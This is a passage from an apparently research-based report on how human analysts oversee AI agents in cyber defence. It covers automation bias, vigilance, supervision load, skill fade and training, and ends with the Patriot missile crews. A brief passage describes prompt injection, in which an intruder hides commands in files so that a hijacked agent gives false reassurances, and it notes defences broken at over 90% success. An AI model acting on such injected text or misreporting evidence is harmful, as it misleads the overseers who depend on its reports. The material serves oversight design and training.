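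Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts still checked its alarms. They spent about 53% longer on malicious emails than the control group, and they accepted the false alarm about as often as the controls made the same mistake without seeing a verdict (54% against 48%, a difference that could be chance). But when the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of them missed it, compared with 17% of the controls.

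The controls also wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared, compared with 14% for the analysts who saw its verdict. The two groups were about equally good at telling the emails apart. On d′, a standard measure that combines correct detections with false alarms, the controls scored about 1.3 and those who saw the verdict about 1.2. Seeing the verdict mostly made analysts more willing to call an email harmless, so "misuse" only partly describes the result.

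Whether that was a mistake depends on how much harm a missed attack does. In the experiment, a correct verdict earned an analyst four points if the email was malicious but only one if it was harmless. The table applies this scoring to 20 emails that the agent has cleared, one of them wrongly.

| How the 20 cleared emails are handled | Chance of catching the malicious one | Harmless emails wrongly flagged | Expected points |
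|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst without the agent | 83% | 6.7 | 15.7 |
| Analyst who sees the agent's verdict | 54% | 2.7 | 18.5 |
| Nobody checks | 0% | 0 | 19.0 |

Under this scoring, accepting every clearance unread does best, so the analysts who relied on the agent were behaving sensibly. If catching the malicious email is worth more than about five points, it is better to have an analyst review the agent's clearances. Above about 14 points, the analyst does better without seeing the agent's verdict. For a firm that might lose its payroll system to one successful phishing email, the value is probably well above 14. The calculation ignores analysts' time, which would raise both thresholds.

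Bono concludes instead that there is little benefit in showing analysts the emails the agent has cleared, since they tend to agree with it. Microsoft's product already closes such cases by itself, which saves a great deal of work. But the analysts in the experiment still caught more than half of the wrong clearances, all of which would be missed if the agent closed its own cases.

The experiment also suggests that calibrating operators' trust to an agent's average reliability may not prevent misses. These analysts had accurate figures for the agent's reliability, so overestimating its average performance is unlikely to explain their misses. They had no way to tell which of the 20 clearances was wrong. Each person saw only one wrongly cleared email, and the researchers had invented the errors, so the exact percentages may not apply to mistakes the agent makes by itself.

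### What analysts kept and what they struck out

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is a field study that shows how analysts relied on an AI system in their ordinary work. Two doctoral students spent 14 months in a university's security operations centre, where they worked as analysts and built an AI companion that gathered evidence about an alert and drafted the report. It could read the centre's data but not change anything, so a bad run wasted only time. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 cases between late April and the end of July 2026.

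The analysts kept some or all of the draft's text in 91% of cases, but agreed with its verdict in only 67% and kept its recommendation in 69%. In 34 cases they removed the recommended action and did not replace it. They relied on the companion much more to collect evidence than to judge it, and a single figure for trust would hide that difference.

The analysts' local knowledge explains some of the disagreement. The companion labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 were the same alert about a tunnelling service. Such a service looks odd in isolation but is ordinary on a network where students run their own devices.

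Banstola and colleagues cannot say whether this was good judgement, because nobody rechecked the cases independently. In all seven cases where the analyst and the companion disagreed about whether activity was malicious or harmless, the analyst chose harmless. The companion was plainly wrong in one, and the researchers thought the other six could have gone either way. The analysts never added an action that the companion had not recommended. Microsoft's participants too readily accepted verdicts of "harmless", and the university's analysts were quick to overrule verdicts of "malicious", so in both places a mistake would most likely be a missed attack. The analysts' habit is natural in a job where most alerts are harmless, but it would help an intruder who used the same tunnelling service.

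In 26 cases the analysts also deleted the companion's statement of uncertainty. Those reports would overstate its certainty to anyone who later used them to judge its record.

### Approvals and interruptions over time

None of these studies followed one person's reliance over hundreds of sessions. The best data of that kind come from programmers rather than cyber-defence operators. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers users of Claude Code, the coding agent that the espionage group misused. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action by default, but users could switch to automatic approval.

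People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent on 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so on about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

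That is plausible, and it resembles a voluntary move from in-the-loop to on-the-loop control. But part of the increase arises because someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one and has little need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder work, as Anthropic acknowledges. In its sample, the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. The data do not include how many harmful actions went ahead, so nobody can tell whether 9% was too many interruptions or too few.

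Programmers also have an advantage over network defenders, because they can usually test the code before anyone depends on it. Anthropic expects the change to be slower, or to take another form, where checking the work needs as much expertise as doing it.

The figures predate a change in the default settings. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that on several plans an automated check would review actions in place of the user, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. Anthropic reports that in its tests the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. When manual approval was the default, switching it off was at least a sign of trust. A user who now leaves the settings alone may trust the agent or may never have thought about it. A security firm that ships its product with automatic response switched on will have the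 same difficulty interpreting its customers' behaviour.

### Explanations, track records and demonstrations

Many designers hope that explanations will help operators trust a system the right amount. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four kinds of explanation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each sorted 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind.

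| Explanation shown | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Trust score, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bar showing the system's confidence | 65% | 18.4 | 54.2 |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 62.7 |
| What would have changed the verdict | 78% | 21.2 | 71.4 |
| A confidence bar with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 | 77.9 |

Rajhans labels the last column "trust calibration", but the scores come from a questionnaire about trust, so a higher score only means that people trusted the system more. Accuracy rose along with trust, which is encouraging, but a test of calibration would also have to compare what people did when the system was right with what they did when it was wrong. Rajhans reports no such comparison. Every condition included an explanation, so the experiment can't show that explaining is better than not explaining. Some of the less experienced participants accepted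 the written reasons uncritically.

Elsewhere the results are mixed. *Trusting the Tool* reviews research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. This fits what happened at the university. In the companion's first four weeks, when it reported its findings as text, analysts used it on three cases, and one analyst insisted on repeating every query by hand. The researchers then attached screenshots of the original web pages, which analysts could check quickly and the companion's text-only model could not have made up. Over the next two months, analysts used the companion on 105 cases, though the quality of its analysis had not changed.

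Genuine evidence can support a false conclusion. In the companion's one clear error, the alert linked to a known malware sample as background reading. The companion looked up the sample and reported it as though it were on the user's machine. A screenshot of that page would have been genuine, but it would not have shown that the malware was on the machine.

Revell (2023), in *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?*, a poster from the British programme, warns evaluators to judge the quality of an explanation separately from the quality of the agent. For example, one of the programme's projects produced a clear, easy-to-use display of the reasons behind each verdict, but the underlying model was poor at recognising malicious insiders. Presentation alone can also change how much operators rely on a system. In the simulated security centre of *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven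 Cyber Defenses*, the phrasing of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts pushed participants towards over-reliance or lasting scepticism.

A track record ought to be better evidence because it concerns the system's results, and people do respond to one, as the analysts in Mohsin and colleagues' war games did. But when only 2% of alarms are real, a system that dismisses every alarm is right 98% of the time. A useful record therefore has to list separately how the system handled real attacks, and on which kinds of machine. After six months, there may still have been too few real attacks to judge how well the system handles them.

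Demonstrations are even weaker evidence, because the developer usually picks the conditions. Frazer-Nash reports positive feedback from the British programme's demonstration day in September 2024, which is evidence of approval but not of calibrated trust. Goodwill towards AI may even do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions marked as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct mistakes in the suggestions if they had more favourable attitudes to AI or if a correction took extra effort. Labelling data is very different from incident response, but a sales demonstration that makes analysts like a product could also make them less likely to correct its mistakes.

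One direct way to reduce over-reliance, listed in *Trusting the Tool*, is to ask people for their own decision before they see the machine's. In the payroll case, the analyst would examine the evidence and record a judgement about the server before seeing the system's verdict. This takes time, so it suits the server better than the laptop. If Microsoft's control group is any guide, it would also bring back false alarms, since the analysts who caught the most wrongly cleared emails also flagged a third of the harmless ones.

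## What supervising does to attention and skill

The analysts in Microsoft's phishing experiment always had an email to judge. Under on-the-loop control, an analyst may have nothing to judge for hours and then have to take over a case that the software could not handle. An approver who reads every proposal, even quickly, learns what is happening on the network and gets some practice at judging it, while a supervisor may have to step in without that knowledge or practice.

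### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how automation can make the human part of a job harder by taking away the easy part. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable. They leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate.
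2. The operator now has to check that the automation is working and take over when it isn't.
3. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for months may have become an inexperienced one.
4. A takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running.
5. The better the automation, the less often the operator has to take over, and the less practice they have had when they do.

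Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

Suppose eight analysts handle 400 incidents a month, or 50 each. If software takes over 95%, each analyst is left with two or three a month. If it takes over 99.5%, the team is left with two a month that the software couldn't handle, and each analyst gets one every four months.

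Operators need two kinds of knowledge that they don't get from watching. One is a general understanding of how the process behaves, which people build up by acting and seeing the results, and recall easily only if they use it often. The other is a picture of what the process is doing now. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An analyst whom the system wakes at night has no such picture, and spending 15 minutes forming one would take about half the time that the average criminal group took to spread in 2025.

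Checking the automation is also hard. If a firm installed software because it decides faster and weighs more evidence than a person can, its operator can't check each decision as it happens and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, as the autopilot did on the China Airlines 747. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Cowen and Williams would rather have weapons automation degrade gracefully, but only if it alerts the operator that it is compensating, so both proposals depend on a clear warning.

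Some of this applies poorly to networks. Bainbridge's inexperienced operators overcorrected and sent the process swinging above and below its target, but isolating a server doesn't require fine manual adjustment. Bainbridge also made exceptions that suit cyber defence. In her view, shutdown should be automatic where it is simple and inexpensive, as it is for the clerk's laptop. Failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and if nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built.

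The paper is mostly argument, supported by other people's studies of plants and cockpits. Later experiments have tested parts of it, with mixed results.

### Attention over a shift

Bainbridge thought it impossible for even a highly motivated person to watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. This comes from research on radar operators in the Second World War, recounted in *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023). The operators began to miss submarines after half an hour, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Mackworth to find out why. Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and press a button whenever it jumped two steps at once. Correct detections fell by 10% in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour session.

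Guidetti and colleagues found only three tasks built to measure the same decline among network defenders, all belonging to the US Air Force. In the earliest, 20 military and civilian cyber defenders watched for three suspicious network addresses they had memorised, and for traffic that rose above a red line on a graph. Their performance began to decline in less than 20 minutes.

The reviewers doubt that we can learn much from this about real analysts. The task fitted on one screen and required no security training, and the alerts were unrelated to each other. Each session lasted 40 minutes, whereas the military cyber defenders in a study they cite worked about ten and a half hours a day. A longer day could make the decline worse, but more varied work might hold people's attention better.

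The same team then built its own simulation, with three screens and tasks that call for some security knowledge. In *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*, Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023) report that people's performance improved over time when the difficulty stayed at its maximum, and declined when the difficulty rose during the session. The decline is hard to attribute to failing attention, because the task itself was getting harder. The improvement may mean that demanding work keeps people alert, or only that they were still learning the task. Either way, the half-hour limit is more of a concern for somebody watching a quiet display, ready to stop the system, than for an analyst with a steady supply of cases.

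### Threats that hardly ever appear

People also miss more threats when threats are rare, even if they are not tired. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in simulated baggage screening, cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% made screeners four times as likely to miss one. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that the targets they look for at work turn up in well under 1% of cases.

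Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested whether people miss more email attacks when attacks are rare. In a simulated clerical job, each participant handled 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60). Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell more and more steeply as the rate approached zero. Each participant at the 1% rate saw only three attacks, so that result depends on pooling many people.

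Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because software that removes most attacks makes a person more likely to miss the rest. The software can still reduce the number of successful attacks. If a filter cuts the attacks from 60 to 3, and the clerk's miss rate rises from 10% to 40% as a result, about one attack succeeds instead of six. The paradox becomes dangerous if the firm assumes that the clerk still catches 90% of the attacks that get through the filter, or if the filter lets through the most harmful ones.

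Rare threats are hardest to catch when there is also a lot to look at. In another of the Air Force tasks that Guidetti and colleagues reviewed, people watched a list of network connections for entries that matched one already on the screen. Either 5% or 20% of the entries were threats, and entries arrived at either 8 or 16 a minute. By the end, people caught about 78% of threats in three of the four combinations, but only 44% when threats were rare and entries came fast. Even in that combination, threats averaged roughly one every 75 seconds, compared with one every 72 minutes on the network in the earlier example, which had 20 attacks a day.

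Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. One explanation is that a screener who has answered "nothing there" a hundred times in a row starts to answer too quickly out of habit. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* instead attributes the misses to lapses of attention. Telling people the right answer each time doesn't seem to help. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who failed to detect rare fake identity documents, this immediate feedback contributed to the errors. A security analyst gets much the same feedback from a long run of alerts that turn out to have been triggered by backups.

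Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In an experiment described in the same paper, people sorted dots into blue and purple, and when blue dots became scarce, they began to call some of the purple ones blue. An analyst who has seen no attacks for weeks might similarly begin to find ordinary traffic suspicious, so a firm can't assume that its supervisors' only errors will be missed attacks.

An attacker can create these conditions on purpose by flooding a centre with harmless alerts, which fills the queue and makes real threats a smaller share of what analysts see.

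### Taking over after a failure

The U.S. Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) describes people who oversee automation as slow to notice a problem and then slow to work out what it is. It attributes this to displays that give too little feedback, the difficulty of watching for long periods, and the change from actively working on a problem to passively receiving information about it.

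A laboratory experiment from 1995 supports the last explanation. An expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, helped people with a navigation task and then failed. Those who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do. The researchers attributed this mostly to the shift from active to passive work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) adds that people recover less well from a failure if the automation had also been carrying out the actions. This suggests that an approver is at a disadvantage too, since the system carries out the actions after the approver clicks "approve".

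A later meta-analysis of 18 such experiments found that with more automation, people tended to perform better in routine operation but worse when they had to take over after a breakdown. It called this pattern the lumberjack effect (the taller the tree, the harder it falls). The analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the automation did, then correlated that ranking with people's performance on a scale from −1 to +1. The correlation was +0.51 for routine performance, from 16 experiments, and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown, from nine.

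The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, with figures of +0.68 and −0.90. The second figure seems to rest on only two experiments, because most of the six did not test a takeover. If this is right, the important step comes before the move from in-the-loop to on-the-loop control. A system that proposes isolating the payroll server has already chosen the action, even if an analyst has to approve it. An analyst who gets only the evidence and must choose the response should be better prepared to take over.

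The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, and Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, doubted that the pattern held for experts doing realistic work. They tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control room simulator and varied how much of each procedure the automation carried out. The crews understood the situation better with more automation, and the predicted decline after a failure did not appear. Defenders of the lumberjack effect replied that weaknesses in the simulation and its measures limit the conclusions the study can support.

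At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), the engineer Mary Cummings described a small experiment in which people operated an army drone either directly or through a computer. The computer helped in normal conditions and slowed things down during a simulated accident, but the people supervising it did no worse than those flying by hand.

So being out of the loop worsens performance in laboratory experiments, but it is uncertain whether it does so among professionals. Nuclear operators may be less affected than most because they know one plant very well and were following set procedures. A security analyst dealing with an intruder in a newly acquired network has neither advantage. But none of these experiments involved cyber defence, so it is a guess that analysts resemble the laboratory participants more than the nuclear operators.

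### Complacency among experts

Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system less closely because it is usually right. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. It occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention.

That matters for supervision by request, which appeals to firms largely because analysts can do something else until the system alerts them. Giving them threat-hunting or report-writing in the meantime creates the conditions under which the review found complacency, while giving them nothing leads to the boredom and monotony that Cowen and Williams list among the causes. Some amount of other work may avoid both problems, but the review's abstract doesn't identify one.

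The review also covers automation bias, the mistakes people make when they rely too much on a decision aid. This bias also affects experts, and teams as well as individuals, and the review concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. That is a strong claim to base on studies up to 2010, but it should worry a firm that relies only on telling analysts to stay alert.

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, argues that "passive monitoring is insufficient" and that the danger grows when people become less engaged, not simply when a system has more autonomy. The essay offers no data for this, but the claim fits the nuclear crews, who had more automation and understood the situation better.

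Operators sometimes take control back from the machine rather than come to rely on it. Bainbridge knew of a plant where they switched the process to manual at night when no manager was present. She considered supervision one of the worst kinds of job because it is very boring and very responsible, yet gives no chance to gain or keep the skills that the responsibility requires. Operators who take back control may be trying to keep their skills as well as showing distrust, so better calibrated trust would not necessarily stop them.

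### How many agents one person can supervise

One attraction of on-the-loop control is that a single analyst can look after several agents. There is a simple way to estimate how many. If an agent runs for T minutes between interventions and each intervention takes t minutes, the limit is

T/t + 1

If each agent runs for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of help, one analyst can supervise at most 30/5 + 1 = 7 agents, because the analyst has time to help the other six while one is running.

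This works only if the agents call in strict rotation. In practice, two will often call at once and one will have to wait. The table comes from a standard queueing calculation in which running and handling times vary randomly around the same averages.

| Agents | Share of the shift spent on calls | Chance that the analyst is busy when an agent calls | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 14% | 0.7 minutes |
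| 4 | 53% | 41% | 2.7 minutes |
| 7 | 81% | 74% | 7.9 minutes |
| 10 | 96% | 92% | 17.3 minutes |

With seven agents, the analyst will probably be busy when an agent calls for help, and the average wait before the analyst looks at the case is nearly eight minutes. That delay is part of d in the break-even condition. With four agents, the average wait would be under three minutes, but the analyst would spend almost half the shift waiting for calls, which a manager might find hard to defend.

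Assuming random timing still underestimates the waits, because agents on the same network tend to need help at the same time. One intruder or faulty update could make all seven call within a minute, and the last would then wait half an hour. The Air Force office observes that automation in aircraft often reduces the workload when there was already little to do and increases it at the busiest moments.

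The five-minute estimate may also be too low. It might cover reading the request and deciding, but not finding out what the agent has been doing for the past half hour. If that takes another five minutes, the limit falls to 30/10 + 1 = 4 agents, even without allowing for simultaneous calls. Five-minute interventions also leave no time to look for agents that should have called but didn't.

The formula also gives a higher limit for agents that fail to ask for help when they need it. An agent that asks once in an eight-hour shift gives a limit of 480/5 + 1 = 97 agents per analyst, whether it asks so rarely because it is excellent or because it does not recognise when it is in trouble. An analyst supervising 97 such agents would get a new case about every five minutes, each from a part of the network they had not looked at that day.

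### Which skills fade

Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. Security centres may face a similar problem. First-tier analysts learn what normal traffic looks like by sorting alerts, and some of them go on to investigate attacks. If software does the sorting, a firm may still have good supervisors for several years but nobody to replace them when they leave.

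People may lose some skills much sooner than others. The analysts at the university security centre used their AI companion mainly to gather evidence and often overruled its verdicts, so they were still practising judgement but not searching logs by hand. Analysts need that skill to check whether the AI's evidence is complete, and to work when an intruder has disabled the AI. Bainbridge raised a similar concern about operators who are used to computer displays and lose them in an emergency.

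*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a controlled study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to think it was secure. This is evidence of poor work and misplaced confidence while using the assistant, not of skill loss. To measure skill loss, a security centre would have to test analysts without their tools before and after some months of using them, with a comparison group to allow for other changes. The test should not be limited to beginners, because Olson found that pilots with moderate experience of an aircraft were the worst at noticing faulty automation.

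### Approval is tiring too

Requiring a person to approve every action is not a safe alternative. An analyst who reviews one action a minute makes 480 decisions in an eight-hour shift, and should refuse about ten if 2% of the proposals are bad. Most of the evidence on rare threats comes from similar tasks, in which people had to pass or reject every bag or identity document and still missed rare threats.

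Operators can also come to perform a required action without paying attention. Bainbridge notes that some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Clicking "approve" demands less of an operator than keeping a log. Bainbridge also cites a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

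Approving a system's actions does not keep people in practice for taking over from it. Bainbridge thought that operators who follow a computer's advice respond more slowly than those who work out the sequence of actions themselves, and get no practice in being "intelligent". But an approver sees more of the network than a supervisor does, which should help them build a picture of its current state.

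The system's recommendation may also mislead the approver. The Air Force office reports that people combine a system's advice with their own understanding, so bad advice makes a mistake more likely, and that decisions may take longer because there is one more thing to consider. Ghanem describes this as a loss of independence. Suppose a system makes 1,000 proposals, 100 of them wrong, and its reviewer misses 20% of errors planted separately by a tester. If the system's own errors were no harder to spot, 20 bad actions would get through. If 50 get through, the ratio of actual to expected failures is 2.5, which means that the reviewer tends to be wrong in the same cases as the system. A firm that knew only the 20% figure would expect fewer than half the failures that actually occur.

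Supervision by request may be easier on people's attention than approval in one respect, because harmful actions can make up a larger share of the cases they see. Take a system that carries out 1,000 containment actions a month, 20 of them seriously harmful, and refers 100 to an analyst. If the analyst had to approve all 1,000, only 2% of the cases would be harmful. If the escalation rule is good enough to put 15 of the harmful actions among the 100, the share rises to 15%, and the analyst should be more likely to notice them. Suppose the analyst catches half of the harmful actions when they make up 2% of the cases and 80% when they make up 15%. The analyst would then stop 12 harmful actions by reviewing the 100 referred cases, compared with 10 by reviewing all 1,000, even though five of the 20 would never be referred.

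With these invented catch rates, the advantage disappears if the rule refers fewer than about 13 of the 20 harmful actions. A person who supervises by veto doesn't have this advantage, because harmful actions are still 2% of everything on the display.

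## Training people to supervise

Supervisors who rarely get a difficult case have to practise on artificial ones. In a 2016 Nextgov article, Meissner and Wells argued that the US military was poorly equipped to provide this practice because it had not designed its training, wargames or tests for on-the-loop control, and most wargames left out autonomous systems. The Pentagon had many cyber ranges (networks built for practice), but it was unclear how many could stage a fight between autonomous systems or record useful results. They blamed these shortcomings for much of the misunderstanding and distrust of cyber autonomy.

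Wells's Pentagon experience makes the description of the ranges somewhat more credible, but the article offers no evidence that poor training caused the distrust. Dotterrer and colleagues, writing ten years later, trace distrust mainly to the systems. Operators cannot see why an agent acted or predict how it will fail, and they know that an attacker may be able to manipulate it. Training could help people predict failures, but it cannot show them why an opaque agent acted. If a system is unreliable, good training should make analysts trust it less. Bad training can also produce too much trust, as the US Army found with its Patriot missile crews in 2003.

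Dotterrer and colleagues describe how organisations that distrust agents delay using them, and so never get the experience they need to write sensible rules for them. Exercises on a range could give an organisation some of that experience without risking its own network, but the confidence it gains there may be misplaced. The same paper cites attacking agents that succeeded on imitation networks and then found nothing on live ones.

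### Exercises in 2026

NATO's cyber defence centre brought AI agents into Crossed Swords, its exercise in offensive cyber operations, according to Kovacs (2026) in *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*. Teige (2026), in *AI Enters NATO’s Cyber Drill*, gives the dates as 2 to 6 November and counts more than 250 participants from over 40 countries. Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, reports that NATO operators also built and deployed agents in an exercise that month with help from OpenAI.

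Building an agent is a good way to learn where it fails. But an attacker whose agent fails can often try again, so an offensive exercise gives little practice at stopping an agent that is about to take down the operator's own payroll server.

At Standoff, a Russian cyber-range event, the attackers had AI teammates, and the defenders spent eight hours trying to work out who was behind the attacks and how dangerous this new opponent was (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ вышел на киберполигон*, "AI has come to the cyber range"). Meissner and Wells had wanted outside "sparring partners" of roughly this kind. Fighting somebody else's agent is useful practice, but supervising one's own is a different job.

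The British programme on autonomous cyber defence came closer to the defender's problem. QinetiQ, a defence contractor, evaluated its defensive agents on two simulated military networks, the second more realistic than the first. It scored them by whether the military mission succeeded, and counted any harm an agent did when nobody was attacking. An exercise for supervisors could use the same scoring, because a supervisor who keeps interrupting sound actions also harms the mission. In April 2025, QinetiQ still listed teamwork between agents and human operators as future work.

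The US Army already has agents doing specialised cyber jobs under human supervision, while commanders decide which risks to leave to the agents, according to TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions*. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said in October that the command was constantly refining this oversight (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). That is reasonable while the agents keep changing, but it means a supervisor's training can go out of date within months.

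### What an approver does not need to know

An analyst who approves a system's actions one at a time has to judge whether each one makes sense. Supervising the system takes additional skills.

| Skill | What it means in the payroll case | How to practise it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the envelope of competence | Remembering that nobody has tested the system on the newly bought company's network | Run the system on familiar and unfamiliar networks and predict where it will fail |
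| Spotting signs of failure | Noticing that it has isolated three healthy machines running the same software | Plant faults among sound actions |
| Taking over midway | Finding out at half past two what it has done since ten past | Start the exercise in the middle of an incident |
| Setting limits in advance | Deciding how many laptops it may isolate in an hour | Write the limits, then run attacks and false alarms against them |

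The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) suggested teaching people the limits of a system's competence by giving them its training history, much as a new commander learns what to expect of a soldier from a service record. For a security agent, the record might list the networks it has worked on, the attacks it missed and the date of its last update. The record would need revising after every update, since a new version may fail where the old one did not.

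Some failures look like competent work. Dotterrer and colleagues explain that a language model reads instructions and data as one stream, so an intruder can hide a command in a file the agent is examining, a technique called prompt injection. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind got past twelve published defences against such manipulation, with success rates above 90%. A hijacked agent might report that the address receiving the clerk's data belongs to a trusted supplier. A supervisor who has seen this in an exercise is more likely to ask where that claim came from.

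Taking over is hard because the analyst has to deal with the system's earlier decisions as well as the intruder. The analyst must find out which accounts the system disabled, which blocks are still in force and which of its claims the original records support. Switching the system off first may be a mistake, because it may also be holding the intruder back. Analysts therefore need to know how to stop new actions while leaving existing blocks in place, and should practise this before a real incident.

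Setting limits is easier to practise, because a trainee can see the result. Suppose a trainee lets the system isolate at most 20 laptops an hour. The instructor runs an attack that infects 60 laptops, then a faulty update that makes 60 healthy ones look infected. The limit slows the response to the attack but also reduces the damage from the update. A different limit would change both results, so the trainee has to decide whether responding too slowly or isolating healthy laptops would hurt the firm more.

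### Rehearsals, planted failures and manual drills

The board wanted people and systems to train together, so that each mission rehearsal would also teach the team what to expect of the system. SimSpace's *Building Trust Between Human Analysts and AI Agents Through Repeated Exercises* describes exercises for a security centre in which analysts and agents replay known incidents, work through misleading data and review their mistakes together. In one drill, analysts alternate between deferring to the agent, checking it and overriding it. SimSpace sells cyber ranges and gives no results for these exercises, so its list is only a source of ideas.

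Trainers can also plant failures in an analyst's ordinary work, provided that something intercepts each bad action before it reaches a real server. In the earlier example of 1,000 containment actions a month, 20 of them harmful, adding 20 planted harmful actions raises the harmful share from 2% to about 4%. The higher share alone may make harmful actions easier to notice.

The manager also gets an estimate of the team's catch rate, though a rough one at first. If the team catches 14 of the 20 planted faults, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. After a year at the same rate, with 168 of 240 caught, the range narrows to about 64% to 76%. The best faults to plant are mistakes the agent has actually made, because a reviewer may catch faults a tester invented and still miss errors that are hard for both people and software to spot.

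Unlike a planted fault, a human opponent adapts. The Defense Science Board wanted the opposing side in military exercises to have autonomous systems, and a standing red team (a group that thinks like the enemy) to work on defeating autonomous systems. In a security centre, the red team could try to learn the escalation rule and set off strange but harmless alarms until the analyst is too busy to notice the real attack. It could also disable the agent.

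That last case calls for a manual drill, in which analysts handle an incident without the system. In the team of eight described earlier, each analyst gets a real incident about every four months. A monthly drill would give each of them five cases in that time instead of one. At half a day per person, the drills would take 32 hours a month, or about a fifth of one analyst's time. They seem worth that time, given the harm an outage could do if nobody knew how to handle it.

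There is little evidence that any of this training works. Reminding analysts to stay alert will probably do little, since the 2010 review of complacency found that instructions do not prevent automation bias. Planted failures might work better, because analysts would see the system go wrong instead of only hearing that it can. A firm could check this by planting faults on half of its shifts for three months, then testing all its analysts on new faults mixed with sound actions. The sound actions would show whether analysts had learned to spot faults or just to distrust everything, since either would lead them to catch more faults.

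### The Patriot crews

The longest record of people moving from controlling a machine to supervising it comes from the Patriot air-defence system. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. Nahavandi described it as a weapon that waits for an operator to confirm, which is true only of its semi-automatic mode.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the change. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly, and when it entered service in 1984 the Army's guidance was not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for a person to control each step. The Army was impressed,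 and it then cut training and put less experienced people in the crews, although Hawley warned in a 1992 paper about relying on automatic mode.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements. Nine of them shot down ballistic missiles, and the other two shot down friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew (Hawley and Mares, 2007, *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*).

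Patriot had misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. Afterwards, some units in effect improvised an approval step by keeping the system in automatic mode but putting their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired.

The second loss happened under that arrangement. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending the crews to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no missile there, the interceptor hit the F/A-18. Hawley writes that the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure what the order would do.

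The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgement, and called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley argues that the crews trusted the machine, as the Army had taught them to. The general who asked for Hawley's investigation described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

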